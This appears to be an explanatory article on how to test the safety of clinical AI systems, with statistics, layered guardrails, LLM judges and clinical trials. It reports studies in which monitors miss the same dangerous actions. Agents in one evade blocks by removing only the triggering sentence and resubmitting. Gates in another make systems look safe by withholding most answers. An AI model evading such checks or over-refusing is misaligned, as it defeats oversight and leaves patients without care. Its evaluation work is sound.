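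*From risk classification to clinical action* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found no major safety errors in 140 chatbot answers about preventing foot ulcers in people with diabetes. The answers came from five chatbots and concerned only 20 patients. For any one chatbot, the zero-failure formula therefore gives an upper limit of 13.9% on the rate of major safety errors, compared with 2.1% if all 140 answers are counted as separate cases.

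Cases that are merely similar fall somewhere between one case and many. Statisticians estimate the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

effective sample = n ÷ design effect

Here m is the number of cases in each cluster and ρ is how similar the results within a cluster are, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (identical). The Utah team's questions came in groups of four on the same topic, and two of the three flagged English answers fell in one group. If ρ were 0.3, the design effect would be 1.9 and the 100 questions would be worth about 53 independent questions. Kaur warns that using this smaller number in the zero-failure formula gives only an approximation, but it is much better than ignoring the clusters.

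Miller measured the effect of shared passages on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for it tripled the standard error, the usual measure of a score's uncertainty. Standard error falls with the square root of the sample size, so those questions carried about as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

Repeated runs show whether a system is consistent, but they can't replace new cases. They average out the randomness in the system's answers to each question, not the randomness in which questions the tester chose. In one of Miller's examples, running every question four times halves the variance (the square of the standard error), and no number of runs can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

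Graders' mistakes add uncertainty that the usual confidence interval leaves out. Eroğlu and Eroğlu graded 1,080 answers themselves and initially disagreed on 120. If the renewal assistant's graders spot only 80% of unsafe renewals, 5,990 cases without a flag rule out a rate of 0.0625%, and the developer needs about 7,500 to rule out 0.05%. If the graders also wrongly flag one safe renewal in 1,000, they will produce about six false flags in 5,990 cases, so someone has to check every flag before counting it as a failure.

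Evidence is often weakest for small subgroups. If 4% of the assistant's 5,990 test patients had advanced kidney disease, there would be about 240 of them. Even with no failures in that group, the upper limit on its failure rate would be about 1.2%, some 25 times the pass mark. To make the same claim about this group as about patients overall, the developer would need to test about 5,990 patients with the disease. Failure rates can differ greatly between kinds of case. In the cervical screening study, the three chatbots together made unsafe major errors in 3.1% of answers on simple scenarios and 29% on the most complex.

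Adding test cases doesn't help if they are unlike the inputs the system will receive in use. Kaur compared two public safety benchmarks with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. The benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. If a system completes such a test with no failures, the result puts an upper bound on its failure rate for similar prompts, but not for ordinary use.

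### Harms too rare to count

A fault that affects one renewal in 10,000 has a 55% chance of going unseen in 5,990 test cases, but would appear about five times a year in use. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) predicts that events too rare to appear in testing will happen regularly after release because so many people use these models. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes 29,956 test cases without a fault, and ruling out one in a million takes about three million. Kaur argues that for harms this rare, developers should stop building bigger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

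One option is to include more dangerous cases in the test. In the invented example, 2% of proposals are unsafe, so a pass mark of 0.05% means that at most 2.5% of the unsafe proposals may get past both the guardrail and the prescriber. If the developer tested 119 unsafe proposals and the two layers stopped all of them, that would rule out a miss rate of 2.5%. This is far fewer cases than 5,990 random requests, but that number depends on the 2% being right. If 4% of proposals were really unsafe, the layers could miss only 1.25% of them. Prescribers who see one dangerous renewal after another may also become more alert than usual.

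When an enriched test's results are weighted by the real mix of cases, the estimate can depend on very few cases. Wen and colleagues chose five patients from each of four risk categories, although 46% of the eligible patients were in the lowest-risk category. The chatbots disagreed with the experts about some aspect of referral in 12 of 100 answers. Weighting by the real mix raises that to about 16%, because most of the disagreements concerned lower-risk patients, but almost half the weight then falls on the five patients in the lowest-risk category. Enriched tests are better at revealing weaknesses than at estimating overall rates. *Boundary-stratified safety evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support* recommends testing cases where guidelines are uncertain, because these reveal differences between models that don't show up in average accuracy.

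Red teaming can provide stronger evidence if the developer knows how good the red team is. Kaur suggests testing the team on a system with a known fault. The renewal assistant's developer could secretly switch off the rule on naproxen and warfarin in some copies. Suppose the team reports a serious fault in 90% of the sabotaged copies and 10% of the sound ones. If the team then searches the real system and finds nothing, the odds of such a fault fall to a ninth of what they were. If the team had reported faults in 85% of the sound copies too, finding nothing would cut the odds by only a third. The whole search counts as one trial, however many prompts the team writes, because each prompt depends on the answers to earlier ones. The result applies only to faults like the planted ones.

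Developers can also count a more common error that leads to the rare harm. The renewal assistant's pass mark already does this, since it is based on unsafe renewals instead of serious injuries. If one in every 100 unsafe renewals causes a serious injury, checking the injury rate directly would take about 600,000 renewals without an injury, or 12 years of use. Counting the more common error works only while the share of unsafe renewals that cause injury stays about the same. If an update stopped the assistant from renewing unneeded skin creams but didn't fix the naproxen problem, unsafe renewals would fall but bleeds would not.

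*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a way to use a small test to forecast problems in deployment. Testers estimate how likely each of many prompts is to produce a bad answer, measure how the highest of these probabilities grow as they add prompts, and extend the trend to the number of prompts expected in use. The forecast can reveal problems that would appear at scale even if the small test found none. It can be wrong if real users make kinds of requests that the small test didn't contain.

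For some hazards, the system's design is better evidence than any sample. Engineers can inspect the fixed rule on naproxen and warfarin and test it with every brand name and code for the two drugs. They can then say that the rule will block the combination whenever the record lists both. No number of sampled conversations could establish this for a language model.

Any remaining uncertainty may have to be resolved during monitored use. Arnold & Porter report that the FDA is asking whether it could accept more uncertainty when it authorises a device if the maker then monitors it closely, re-evaluates it and controls changes. Drug regulators already rely on studies after approval. In *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, researchers planned to follow 1,250 patients who received an inhaled painkiller. If none developed liver problems, that would be enough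 to rule out a rate above 2.4 per 1,000. But they expected about 16 cases because some patients develop liver problems without the drug, so they added a comparison group. The renewal assistant would also need a comparison group, since some people on warfarin bleed without taking naproxen.

Patients bear the risk while evidence from use comes in. The assistant would process 5,990 renewals in about six weeks, and if its true error rate were ten times the pass mark, about 30 unsafe renewals would reach patients. A report of no harm also means little unless someone has looked for harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of such reports to ask how thoroughly the researchers searched, how many patients they studied and for how long. Waiting for evidence from use is easiest to defend when staff can detect and reverse an error quickly, as when a pharmacist can recall a prescription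 before the patient collects it, and much harder to defend when the first sign of a fault could be a death.

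## Test the layers together

The renewal assistant's invented residual rate comes from multiplying the share of unsafe proposals by each layer's miss rate:

2% × 10% × 20% = 0.04%

That meets the pass mark of 0.05%. But the prescriber's 20% miss rate has to apply to the unsafe renewals that got past the guardrail. If the developer measured it on a sample of all unsafe renewals, multiplying the rates can give the wrong answer.

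Suppose half the unsafe renewals are easy to spot, such as a drug the patient is allergic to, and both layers always catch them. The other half are hard to spot, such as a dose that has become too high because the patient's kidneys have slowly worsened. The guardrail catches 80% of the hard ones and the prescriber 60%, so their overall catch rates are still 90% and 80%. But of the 500 hard cases a year, the guardrail misses 100, and the prescriber misses 40 of those. The residual rate is 0.08%, so the assistant fails.

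The general rule for two layers is

share missed by both = (first miss rate × second miss rate) + covariance

The covariance measures how much the same cases are difficult for both layers. Here it is 2%, as large as the product of the two miss rates, so the layers together miss 4% of unsafe renewals instead of 2%. It would be zero if their mistakes were unrelated, and negative if each layer tended to catch the cases the other missed. Testing each layer separately can't reveal the covariance. A prescriber who misses 200 of 1,000 unsafe renewals might miss all 100 that got past the guardrail or none of them, so the residual rate could be anywhere from zero to 0.2%.

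### Which layers fail together

Safety engineers often compare layers of protection to slices of Swiss cheese. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) explains that an accident normally happens only when the holes in every slice line up. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a classic experiment by Knight and Leveson, who tested programs that different people had written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the hard parts of a problem.

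Language models can also miss the same cases. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested automatic checks on 560 dangerous actions that a software agent might take, such as deleting a company's database. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their mistakes were unrelated, 1.1% of the actions would have got past both judges, but 5.2% did. A set of fixed rules missed 13.4% on its own, but only 1.3% got past both the rules and one judge, close to the 1.4% expected if their mistakes were unrelated.

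Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent independent layers:

n = ln(share missed by all layers) ÷ ln(g)

where g is the geometric mean of the layers' separate miss rates. The two judges come out at about 1.3 layers, and the rules with a judge at about 2.1. The data were too few to prove that the rules and the judges fail independently. And on a set of cases that the rules weren't written for, the rules missed 53%, so a layer can be independent and still not much use.

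*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) found a similar split in medicine. The study planted 416 single errors, such as a tenfold overdose or a skipped blood test, in correct runs of an AI agent working with simulated health records. A rule-based checker caught 71% of them, a majority vote of six language models caught 87%, and the two together caught 97%. The vote caught all the wrong drug and test codes, while the rules caught none, but the rules caught 70% of misreported values and the vote only 35%. Using six models instead of one added little. The best single model flagged faulty runs 81 percentage points more often than correct ones, and combining all six raised that gap to about 85 points.

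Voting can also give false reassurance. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested four teams of three models each on RadSaFE-200, a set of 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. Without reference material, all three members chose the same wrong answer on 5.9% of questions on average. If their errors were independent and each model was wrong as often as the study's average model, all three would be wrong on less than 2%. The team of the largest models, given retrieved articles, answered 26 questions wrongly and was unanimous on 18 of them, so a doctor who took agreement as a sign of safety would have had no warning of those 18 errors.

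People and software can also share weaknesses. In *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring* (2026), instructions to the model eliminated invented identities, and a human reviewer caught all of those too. Most of the fabrications that remained were plausible new claims, and about half of such claims also survived human review. As in the invented example, both layers stopped the easy cases and let some of the hard ones through.

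A developer should therefore prefer layers that work in different ways and use different information. Asking the patient about new drugs is one such layer, because it doesn't depend on the record. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) leaves open whether the layers around AI agents fail independently enough to provide assurance, so the developer has to measure how independently they fail.

### Record every verdict on the same cases

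The renewal assistant's developer could collect 200 unsafe renewals and run them with the guardrail recording its verdicts but blocking nothing. Prescribers then judge all 200 without seeing those verdicts. On the invented figures, the results would be:

| | Prescriber catches | Prescriber misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail catches | 148 | 32 | 180 |
| Guardrail misses | 12 | 8 | 20 |
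| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

The prescriber caught 160 of the 200 unsafe renewals (80%), but only 12 of the 20 that the guardrail missed (60%). The developer should report the second figure, because it determines how many unsafe renewals reach patients. With only 20 cases, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%, so this test needs many more unsafe cases than a test of the guardrail alone.

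Removing one layer at a time shows what each contributes. Scaled up to a year, the results would be 200 unsafe renewals let through by the prescriber alone, 100 by the guardrail alone, and 40 by the two together. A layer can look good by itself and contribute nothing. When Yang added cloud computing rules to the fixed rules, the miss rate of the rules fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, but they caught no more of the dangerous actions that any three of the judges had let through. A developer who tested only the rules would have thought the whole system had improved.

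Prescribers may review renewals differently when the guardrail has already caught some of the unsafe ones, so the developer also needs to test the product exactly as practices will use it, with the same model version, instructions, retrieval, thresholds and review screen. Small differences in the information a layer receives can greatly affect how well it works. Given only the agent's final answer, Ghafouri's judges flagged 56% of correct runs and could not distinguish them from faulty ones. Given the agent's actions and what the health record returned, they flagged 7% of correct runs and caught most of the errors. Adding the agent's reasoning made them worse at spotting misreported values.

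How a checker works can also affect which errors it shares with others. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) compared a single language-model judge of clinical notes with a three-stage checking process. A physician reviewed ten notes on which the two methods disagreed and sided with the three-stage process every time. In six of the ten, that process had correctly named a fact that the researchers removed from the note. The developer's test cases should therefore include dangerous omissions, or layers that all miss them will look more reliable than they are.

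### Count the false alarms

The same test needs safe renewals too. Suppose the guardrail flags 5% of them. Of the 49,000 safe renewals a year it flags 2,450, and it also flags 900 of the 1,000 unsafe ones. That makes 3,350 flags, or 6.7% of all renewals, and only 900 of them, about 27%, are right. In general,

share of flags that are right = u × c ÷ (u × c + (1 − u) × f)

where u is the share of proposals that are unsafe, c is the catch rate and f is the share of safe proposals flagged.

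| Safe renewals flagged | False alarms a year | All flags a year | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 490 | 1,390 | 65% |
| 2% | 980 | 1,880 | 48% |
| 5% | 2,450 | 3,350 | 27% |
| 10% | 4,900 | 5,800 | 16% |

Real checkers can do worse. In the NHS medication study by Normand and colleagues, the model that flagged every patient with a problem correctly cleared only 83.1% of patients without one. If the renewal assistant's guardrail had the same error rates, it would raise nearly 8,300 false alarms a year, and about one flag in nine would be correct. Ghafouri calculates that if one run in 100 contained an error, only 25% of the best judge's warnings would be correct.

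If a prescriber spends five minutes on each flag, 3,350 flags take about 280 hours a year, more than 200 of them on safe renewals. The effect on attention may be more serious, because prescribers have reason to dismiss flags quickly when three in four are false. The original calculation assumes that every renewal the guardrail stops stays stopped. If prescribers wrongly released just six of the 900 unsafe renewals it flagged, 26 would reach patients instead of 20, and the assistant would miss its pass mark.

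How a test counts escalations can therefore change its result. One of Yang's judges often referred actions for human review instead of blocking them. It missed 1.4% of dangerous actions if a referral counts as a catch and 9.8% if it doesn't. Changing how referrals were counted reversed five of the study's conclusions. The renewal assistant's developer should follow each escalated case through to the prescriber's decision and count it as caught only if the prescriber refuses the renewal.

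Adding layers also increases false alarms, because any one layer can stop a safe renewal. Two checkers that each independently flag 5% of safe renewals would together flag 9.75%. Checkers that err independently catch more unsafe renewals together than checkers that make the same mistakes, but they also stop more safe ones, so the developer has to measure both effects.

### Whole systems under test

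Researchers have begun to test clinical language models together with their safeguards, but none of the studies in this section used live patients.

Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran (2026), in *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*, tested five models with the same five rule-based gates. The gates check that the model has filled in a safety form correctly, stays within its role, doesn't recommend treatment when information is missing, has opened the right patient's record, and answers altered versions of a case consistently. If an answer breaks a rule, the model gets up to two attempts to repair it. The researchers scored each system with and without handoff. With handoff, a message telling the user to consult a clinician replaces any answer that still fails. Without it, the user gets the original answer. The results below come from 200 synthetic cases.

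| Model | Answers delivered, with handoff | Rule violations reaching the user, with handoff | Rule violations reaching the user, without handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 21.5% | 3.0% | 79.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.5% | 1.0% | 34.5% |
| Meditron 7B | 88.5% | 3.0% | 13.0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 99.0% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With handoff, all five systems look similarly safe, but the weakest model reaches that level by withholding almost four in five of its answers. No clinician handled the withheld cases, so the study doesn't show what would have happened to those patients.

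The larger problem is that the score counts violations of the same rules that the gates enforce. In a further test on 2,935 cases from records at three hospital sites, a larger Llama model with handoff had no violations. An emergency physician then reviewed 30 of the answers that the gates had allowed and judged five potentially harmful, two of them at the most severe level. The errors included a misread laboratory result and an unsuitable drug. A review of 30 answers by one physician can't give a precise rate (the 95% interval is 7% to 34%), but it shows that an answer can follow all the rules and still be potentially harmful. The renewal assistant's final score likewise has to come from clinicians' judgement of what patients receive, not from its own guardrail.

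*Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI agents at the Charité hospital in Berlin, using a separate answer key. The agents had to write summaries and update follow-up records for 48 invented cases, most of which also had a version with a misleading document, such as a transfer letter naming the wrong lung. With only basic access controls, 19.4% of 546 runs contained a serious error. Adding fixed rules reduced this to 16.7%, a drop small enough to be chance, and adding a language-model checker on top of the rules reduced it to 13.2%. The errors were concentrated in certain cases. Without the added safeguards, all six agents made serious errors on three cases, and none did on 21. In a test on two agents, replacing the checker with a larger model didn't reduce errors further.

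About two-thirds of the blocks in that study were unnecessary, and a serious error remained in 41 of the 170 runs with at least one correct block. Some errors remained because the agent removed only the sentence that triggered the block and resubmitted the misleading content. A developer who counted blocks would have overestimated their benefit.

*CareGuardAI*, for example, tests its system by removing one layer at a time. The system has a checker for clinical danger, a checker for invented facts, and an input step that classifies the patient's question, can ask about matters such as pregnancy, and gives the model safety instructions. On 200 questions designed to provoke invented facts, the whole system produced acceptable answers 99.5% of the time. This fell to 98% without the checker for clinical danger, 58% without the checker for invented facts, and 39% without the input step.

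These figures are hard to trust, because the system's own checkers decided what was acceptable. In a separate test, the checker for invented facts was only moderately good at telling true answers from false ones. Given one of each, it would rank them correctly about 77% of the time. In the removal test, the version with both checkers sent back 0.5% of drafts, while the version with only the invented-facts checker sent back 60.5%. A second checker shouldn't make the system send back fewer first drafts, so the versions may have differed in more than the missing layer.

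SaFE-Scale varied the information given to the models rather than the checks on their answers. Wind and colleagues gave 34 models the same 200 questions under six conditions. A radiologist had marked in advance which wrong answers could seriously harm a patient. They called a high-risk error confident if the model repeated it consistently when asked again.

| Information given to the model | Correct | High-risk errors | Confident high-risk errors |
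|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| Clinician's notes supporting the right answer | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| The same notes plus one distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Articles from a single search | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| Report from a multi-step search | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |
| As much retrieved text as fits | 74.0% | 10.6% | 6.0% |

The multi-step search gave more correct answers than the single search but also more high-risk errors, so a developer who chose by accuracy would have picked the riskier design. The clinician's notes show an upper limit on performance rather than a realistic option, because the clinician knew the answers when writing them. The risk labels are uncertain, because a second radiologist agreed with the first on only 60% of the high-risk labels.

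### When another layer makes matters worse

An extra check takes time and can wrongly block useful work. *CareGuardAI* takes about 13.8 seconds per question, which is fine for a patient asking about vitamins. Waiting a weekend for a prescriber is more serious, as the epilepsy tablets in the hazard log show. In one of the Charité runs, the safeguards wrongly blocked an agent's summary four times. The agent finished without a serious error but never saved the summary, so a colleague would not have been able to find it.

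A system that refuses too often can look safe in test results. On 1,000 difficult questions from HealthBench, Wu and colleagues' gates reduced a small model's violations to zero but let through only 9.8% of its answers. The emergency physician in the same study found none of 20 intercepted answers harmful, but all 20 lacked critical information because the patient was told only to consult a clinician. For someone who can't get an appointment, that may be worse than an imperfect answer. *CareGuardAI* has a milder version of this problem, since it may refer people with low-risk questions to a doctor unnecessarily.

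Adding a layer can also make the people in the existing layers less careful. Suppose the prescriber, working alone, catches 80% of unsafe renewals and lets through 200 a year. The developer adds a weak guardrail that catches 30%, leaving 700. If prescribers then relax and catch 70% instead of 80%, 210 reach patients, more than before. This can't happen with the guardrail in the main example, because it leaves only 100 unsafe renewals in total. But prescribers would still find it harder to stay alert, because with 5% of safe renewals flagged, only about one in 470 of the unflagged renewals would be unsafe, compared with one in 50 without a guardrail.

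The developer should remove a layer that takes time or attention but doesn't stop anything the other layers miss. Wu and colleagues tried adding a trained model to sort answers before the repair step, found no further benefit, and recommended the simpler design.

### A new model needs a new test of the whole

Suppose the foundation model's supplier releases a version that makes none of the easy errors. The share of the renewal assistant's proposals that are unsafe halves to 1%. But all 500 remaining unsafe proposals contain hard errors. The guardrail still misses 100 of them, and the prescriber still misses 40 of those, so the residual rate stays at 0.08%. The guardrail's overall catch rate falls from 90% to 80%, although nobody has changed it, and only 14% of its flags are now correct. A developer who combined the new unsafe rate with the old catch rates would calculate a residual rate of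 0.02% and release a system that fails.

The published tests also suggest that a model and its safeguards need to be evaluated together. In the Charité study, serious errors ranged from 7.3% to 27.1% across agents before the researchers added any safeguards, and that difference was larger than the reduction the safeguards achieved. Wind and colleagues found that the information a model received explained 45% of the variation in high-risk errors, while the model's family explained 8%. Part of that difference comes from the study's design, because two of the six conditions included notes supporting the right answer. Wind and colleagues still advise against recording a model upgrade as a safety improvement until someone has repeated the safety measurements.

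Even a change meant to improve safety can interfere with another layer. When Wu and colleagues trained a small Llama model on examples from their safety benchmark, its violations without the gates rose from 23.8% to 40.8% on fresh cases. The model had stopped filling in the safety form in a format the gates could read, though its clinical reasoning hadn't got worse. Adding 400 examples of the correct format cut violations to 7.1%.

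Upgrading the checker along with the model may not solve this. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites research in which more capable models made more similar mistakes, and models acting as judges favoured models that resembled them. The model and checker could each improve on separate tests while the covariance between their errors grew.

A developer also has to know when the model changes. Yang requested one version of a judge and got another in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those, the only sign of the switch was a field recording which version had answered. The renewal assistant should log that field for every request and alert the developer when the value changes.

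## Test it with clinicians and patients

A system that does well on written cases may do worse in a clinic, where patients leave things out and clinicians react to its advice. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of a diagnostic system, MAI-DxO. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that it reached the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

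*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) introduced the benchmark, which is harder than an exam question that supplies all the facts because the system or physician must decide which questions to ask, which tests to order and when to settle on a diagnosis. A separate language model, the "Gatekeeper", holds the case and reveals findings on request. The benchmark also estimates what the tests would cost, so a system can't look efficient by ordering every test.

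But the Gatekeeper is easier to question than a real patient, who may forget when the pain began or fail to mention a drug because it came from a different hospital. The comparison also favours the system because the physicians worked alone and the study included no specialist teams, whereas a generalist with a baffling case would normally call a specialist. Published case conferences end in a diagnosis worth discussing, so they can't show how often a system would send a healthy person for needless tests. Nobody received treatment, so the study can't show whether patients would do better.

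EconoTimes reports that Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians working independently. Microsoft hasn't given a start date.

### When people describe their own symptoms

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a study from Oxford, measured how much performance can fall when people use a chatbot themselves. In the study, 1,298 British adults were given short medical scenarios, such as a sudden, severe headache on a night out. They had to name a condition that could explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally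 would, such as a search engine.

When given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group named a relevant condition more often than the people using the models, and chose the right level of care at least as often.

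Information got lost in both directions between participants and models. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out part of the scenario. The models usually mentioned a relevant condition, but often among others, and participants didn't reliably pick it out. When two people described nearly the same dangerous headache in slightly different words, one was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

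Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients got better results than real people and poorly predicted how real people would do. Simulated patients tend to give a clear account and follow the advice, which is a serious problem for any developer who relies on them.

The participants weren't ill, and someone with a real headache might describe it in more detail or in less. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for details that users leave out. A developer can't show this by running a newer model on the written scenarios, because the older models already did well on those when asked to name the condition.

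The invented renewal assistant's question about new drugs has the same weakness. A scripted patient replies that she started warfarin last month, but a real one might say no because she thinks of the tablets as part of her hospital treatment rather than as a new prescription. The developer could ask several hundred patients whose drugs have recently changed and compare their answers with pharmacy records. If a third of them forget to mention the new drug, the control is much weaker than it looked in the hazard log.

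### Five ways to confirm the results

In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA calls this stage clinical confirmation. Innolitics lists the paper's five approaches in rising order of rigour and patient exposure: retrospective evaluation, silent trials, standardised patients, clinician adjudication and prospective studies. The FDA says a prospective study might not be necessary for every device. According to Arnold & Porter, the agency is asking how companies should choose and justify an approach.

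A retrospective evaluation runs the system on real inputs a clinic has already collected and compares its outputs with known answers or experts' verdicts. It is cheap and puts no patient at risk, and it can reveal that a system doesn't work on another hospital's patients. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested a widely used sepsis warning tool on the records of about 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan. At the alert threshold used in the study, the tool missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts in 18% of all stays.

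Old records can't show how anyone would have responded to the system's output. They also reflect what clinicians did at the time. If a prescriber refused a renewal last year, the patient never took the drug, and nobody can tell from her record whether it would have harmed her. Testing on old records may be enough if the software takes a fixed input and its errors are minor or easy to spot. It is also a sensible check after a small change to a product that has already passed a stronger test.

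A silent trial runs the system on current cases without showing clinicians its output. Unlike a retrospective evaluation, it exposes the system to late letters, record-system outages and recently redesigned forms. Six weeks of the practices' requests would give the renewal assistant's developer about 5,800 proposals, of which roughly 115 would be unsafe under the invented figures. The developer could also count how many hospital letters reach the record before the next renewal request, which it could not learn from written cases.

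The developer needs a rule for what to do when the hidden system spots a danger that the prescriber has missed. Keeping quiet to protect the experiment would be indefensible if the patient were about to receive naproxen with warfarin. One solution is for a clinician outside the practice to review serious disagreements the same day and call the practice if necessary. The developer then records the prescriber's original decision, so the error still counts in the results.

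Giese (2026), in *Early Lessons on What It Takes to Get a Generative AI-Enabled Medical*..., argues that neither of these approaches works for interactive devices. The device's reply changes what the user says next, so a developer can't replay an old conversation through a new model, and a silent model can't take part in a live one. This is right for a therapy chatbot but only partly right for the renewal assistant, which can assess most requests from one message and the patient's record. The assistant can't ask its question about new drugs while running silently, but the developer could have the practices ask every patient that question during the trial.

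A silent trial can justify moving to supervised use, but rarely full release, because it can't show how people respond to the system's advice.

Standardised patients are actors or volunteers who bring a defined problem to a live conversation. They can present the same emergency fifty times, or withhold a symptom such as black stools until the fourth message to see whether the system asks about it. Google tested g-AMIE with actors in this way. Standardised patients are the best option for testing dangers too rare or too serious to wait for in real care. But an actor knows the case in advance and has nothing at stake, and the scenarios still reflect what the developers thought of. For a low-risk product that only gives information, such as what to do about a mild rash, a good set of these conversations may be enough.

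In clinician adjudication, independent clinicians judge real cases and the system's outputs against criteria fixed in advance. It suits outputs with no single right answer, such as a treatment plan. It is a way of scoring, although the FDA lists it as the fourth approach, and Giese points out that the clinicians' verdicts can be used in any of the others. Clinicians can judge only what they see, so a missing hospital letter would mislead them too. Adjudication is enough when an expert with the full facts can tell a safe output from an unsafe one, and when nobody claims that the system improves patients' health.

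A prospective study follows people from when they start using the system, under a plan written beforehand, and often assigns them at random to have it or not. Only such a study can show whether clinicians change their decisions, how much time they spend and what happens to patients. It still tends to miss rare harms, and it tests one version of the product at sites that volunteered. A developer should expect to need a prospective study when the software acts before anyone checks its output, when a mistake could cause permanent injury, or when the company wants to claim that the product improves health.

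### A randomised test of an AI therapist

Limbic, a company that makes AI therapy software, published a study in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026 that combined several of these approaches. According to Giese, whose consultancy advises companies that build such products, 227 volunteers with worries such as low mood or low motivation were randomly assigned to a live, unscripted session with a licensed human therapist, a plain language model, or the same kind of model inside Limbic's safety and reasoning layers. Twenty-two clinicians trained in cognitive behavioural therapy then rated the transcripts without knowing who or what had conducted each session.

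The layered system scored 4.5 on an established scale of therapists' competence, higher than both the plain models, which scored 3.2, and the human therapists. About three-quarters of the AI-led sessions passed a level that only the top tenth of human-led sessions reached. The four foundation models varied in quality on their own, but their scores converged when the researchers added Limbic's layers.

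The study is good evidence that the layers improve the conversation. Giese notes that the scale measures the quality of therapy visible in a transcript, not whether anyone recovers, and that each volunteer had only one session. The volunteers had also said they weren't at risk of harming themselves, so the trial hardly tested the part of the system that detects suicidal messages. In a separate test, that part scored 0.69 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of suicidal messages it caught with the share of its flags that were correct. Excluding people at risk was the responsible choice, but other evidence is still needed to judge whether the detector is safe.

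### Fewer errors, but no clear change in outcomes

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, worked with OpenAI on AI Consult, a tool that uses a language model to check the clinician's notes during a visit. It shows green for no concern, yellow for advice the clinician may want to read, or red for a possible safety problem that the clinician has to look at before continuing. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared visits to clinicians with and without the tool, using data from 39,849 visits at 15 clinics.

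Independent physicians reviewed the notes from 5,666 of those visits. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, in relative terms. Because these figures are based on what clinicians wrote down, some of the improvement could be in record-keeping. A tool that comments on notes may lead people to write fuller ones.

The effect on patients was much less clear. When staff contacted patients afterwards, 3.8% of those whose clinician had AI Consult said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference small enough that it could have been chance. The later randomised trial in Kenya, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, was also inconclusive. Treatment failed for about 2% of patients in both groups.

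These findings are consistent with each other. Most people who visit a primary care clinic get better even after a mistake, so a fall in errors may barely change the recovery rate. Suppose help from AI cut the treatment failure rate by 16%, from 2.0% to about 1.7%. A trial would need about 37,000 patients in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting that change, and neither Kenyan study was that large.

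A developer can therefore reasonably use errors as the main result of a trial, as long as experts expect those errors to cause harm. But the developer shouldn't describe 16% fewer errors as 16% fewer injured patients. The renewal assistant's trial should count unsafe renewals and report bleeds separately, even if there are only two or three.

### Reviewers can follow bad advice

The renewal assistant meets its pass mark only because a prescriber catches 80% of the unsafe renewals that the guardrail misses. The developer needs to test that figure as much as the guardrail's catch rate, and has to test it with prescribers who can see the assistant's recommendation on the screen.

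Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, showed how much an AI recommendation can affect clinicians' diagnoses. They asked 457 US hospital clinicians to judge whether patients with sudden breathing failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some cases included an AI prediction, and some of those predictions came from a model with a built-in bias, such as a tendency to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over.

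| What clinicians saw | Change in diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI prediction | 73.0% (baseline) |
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 points |

The explanations highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model. They should have exposed the biased model, because it often relied on irrelevant parts of the image. But the 2.2-point difference they made could easily be due to chance.

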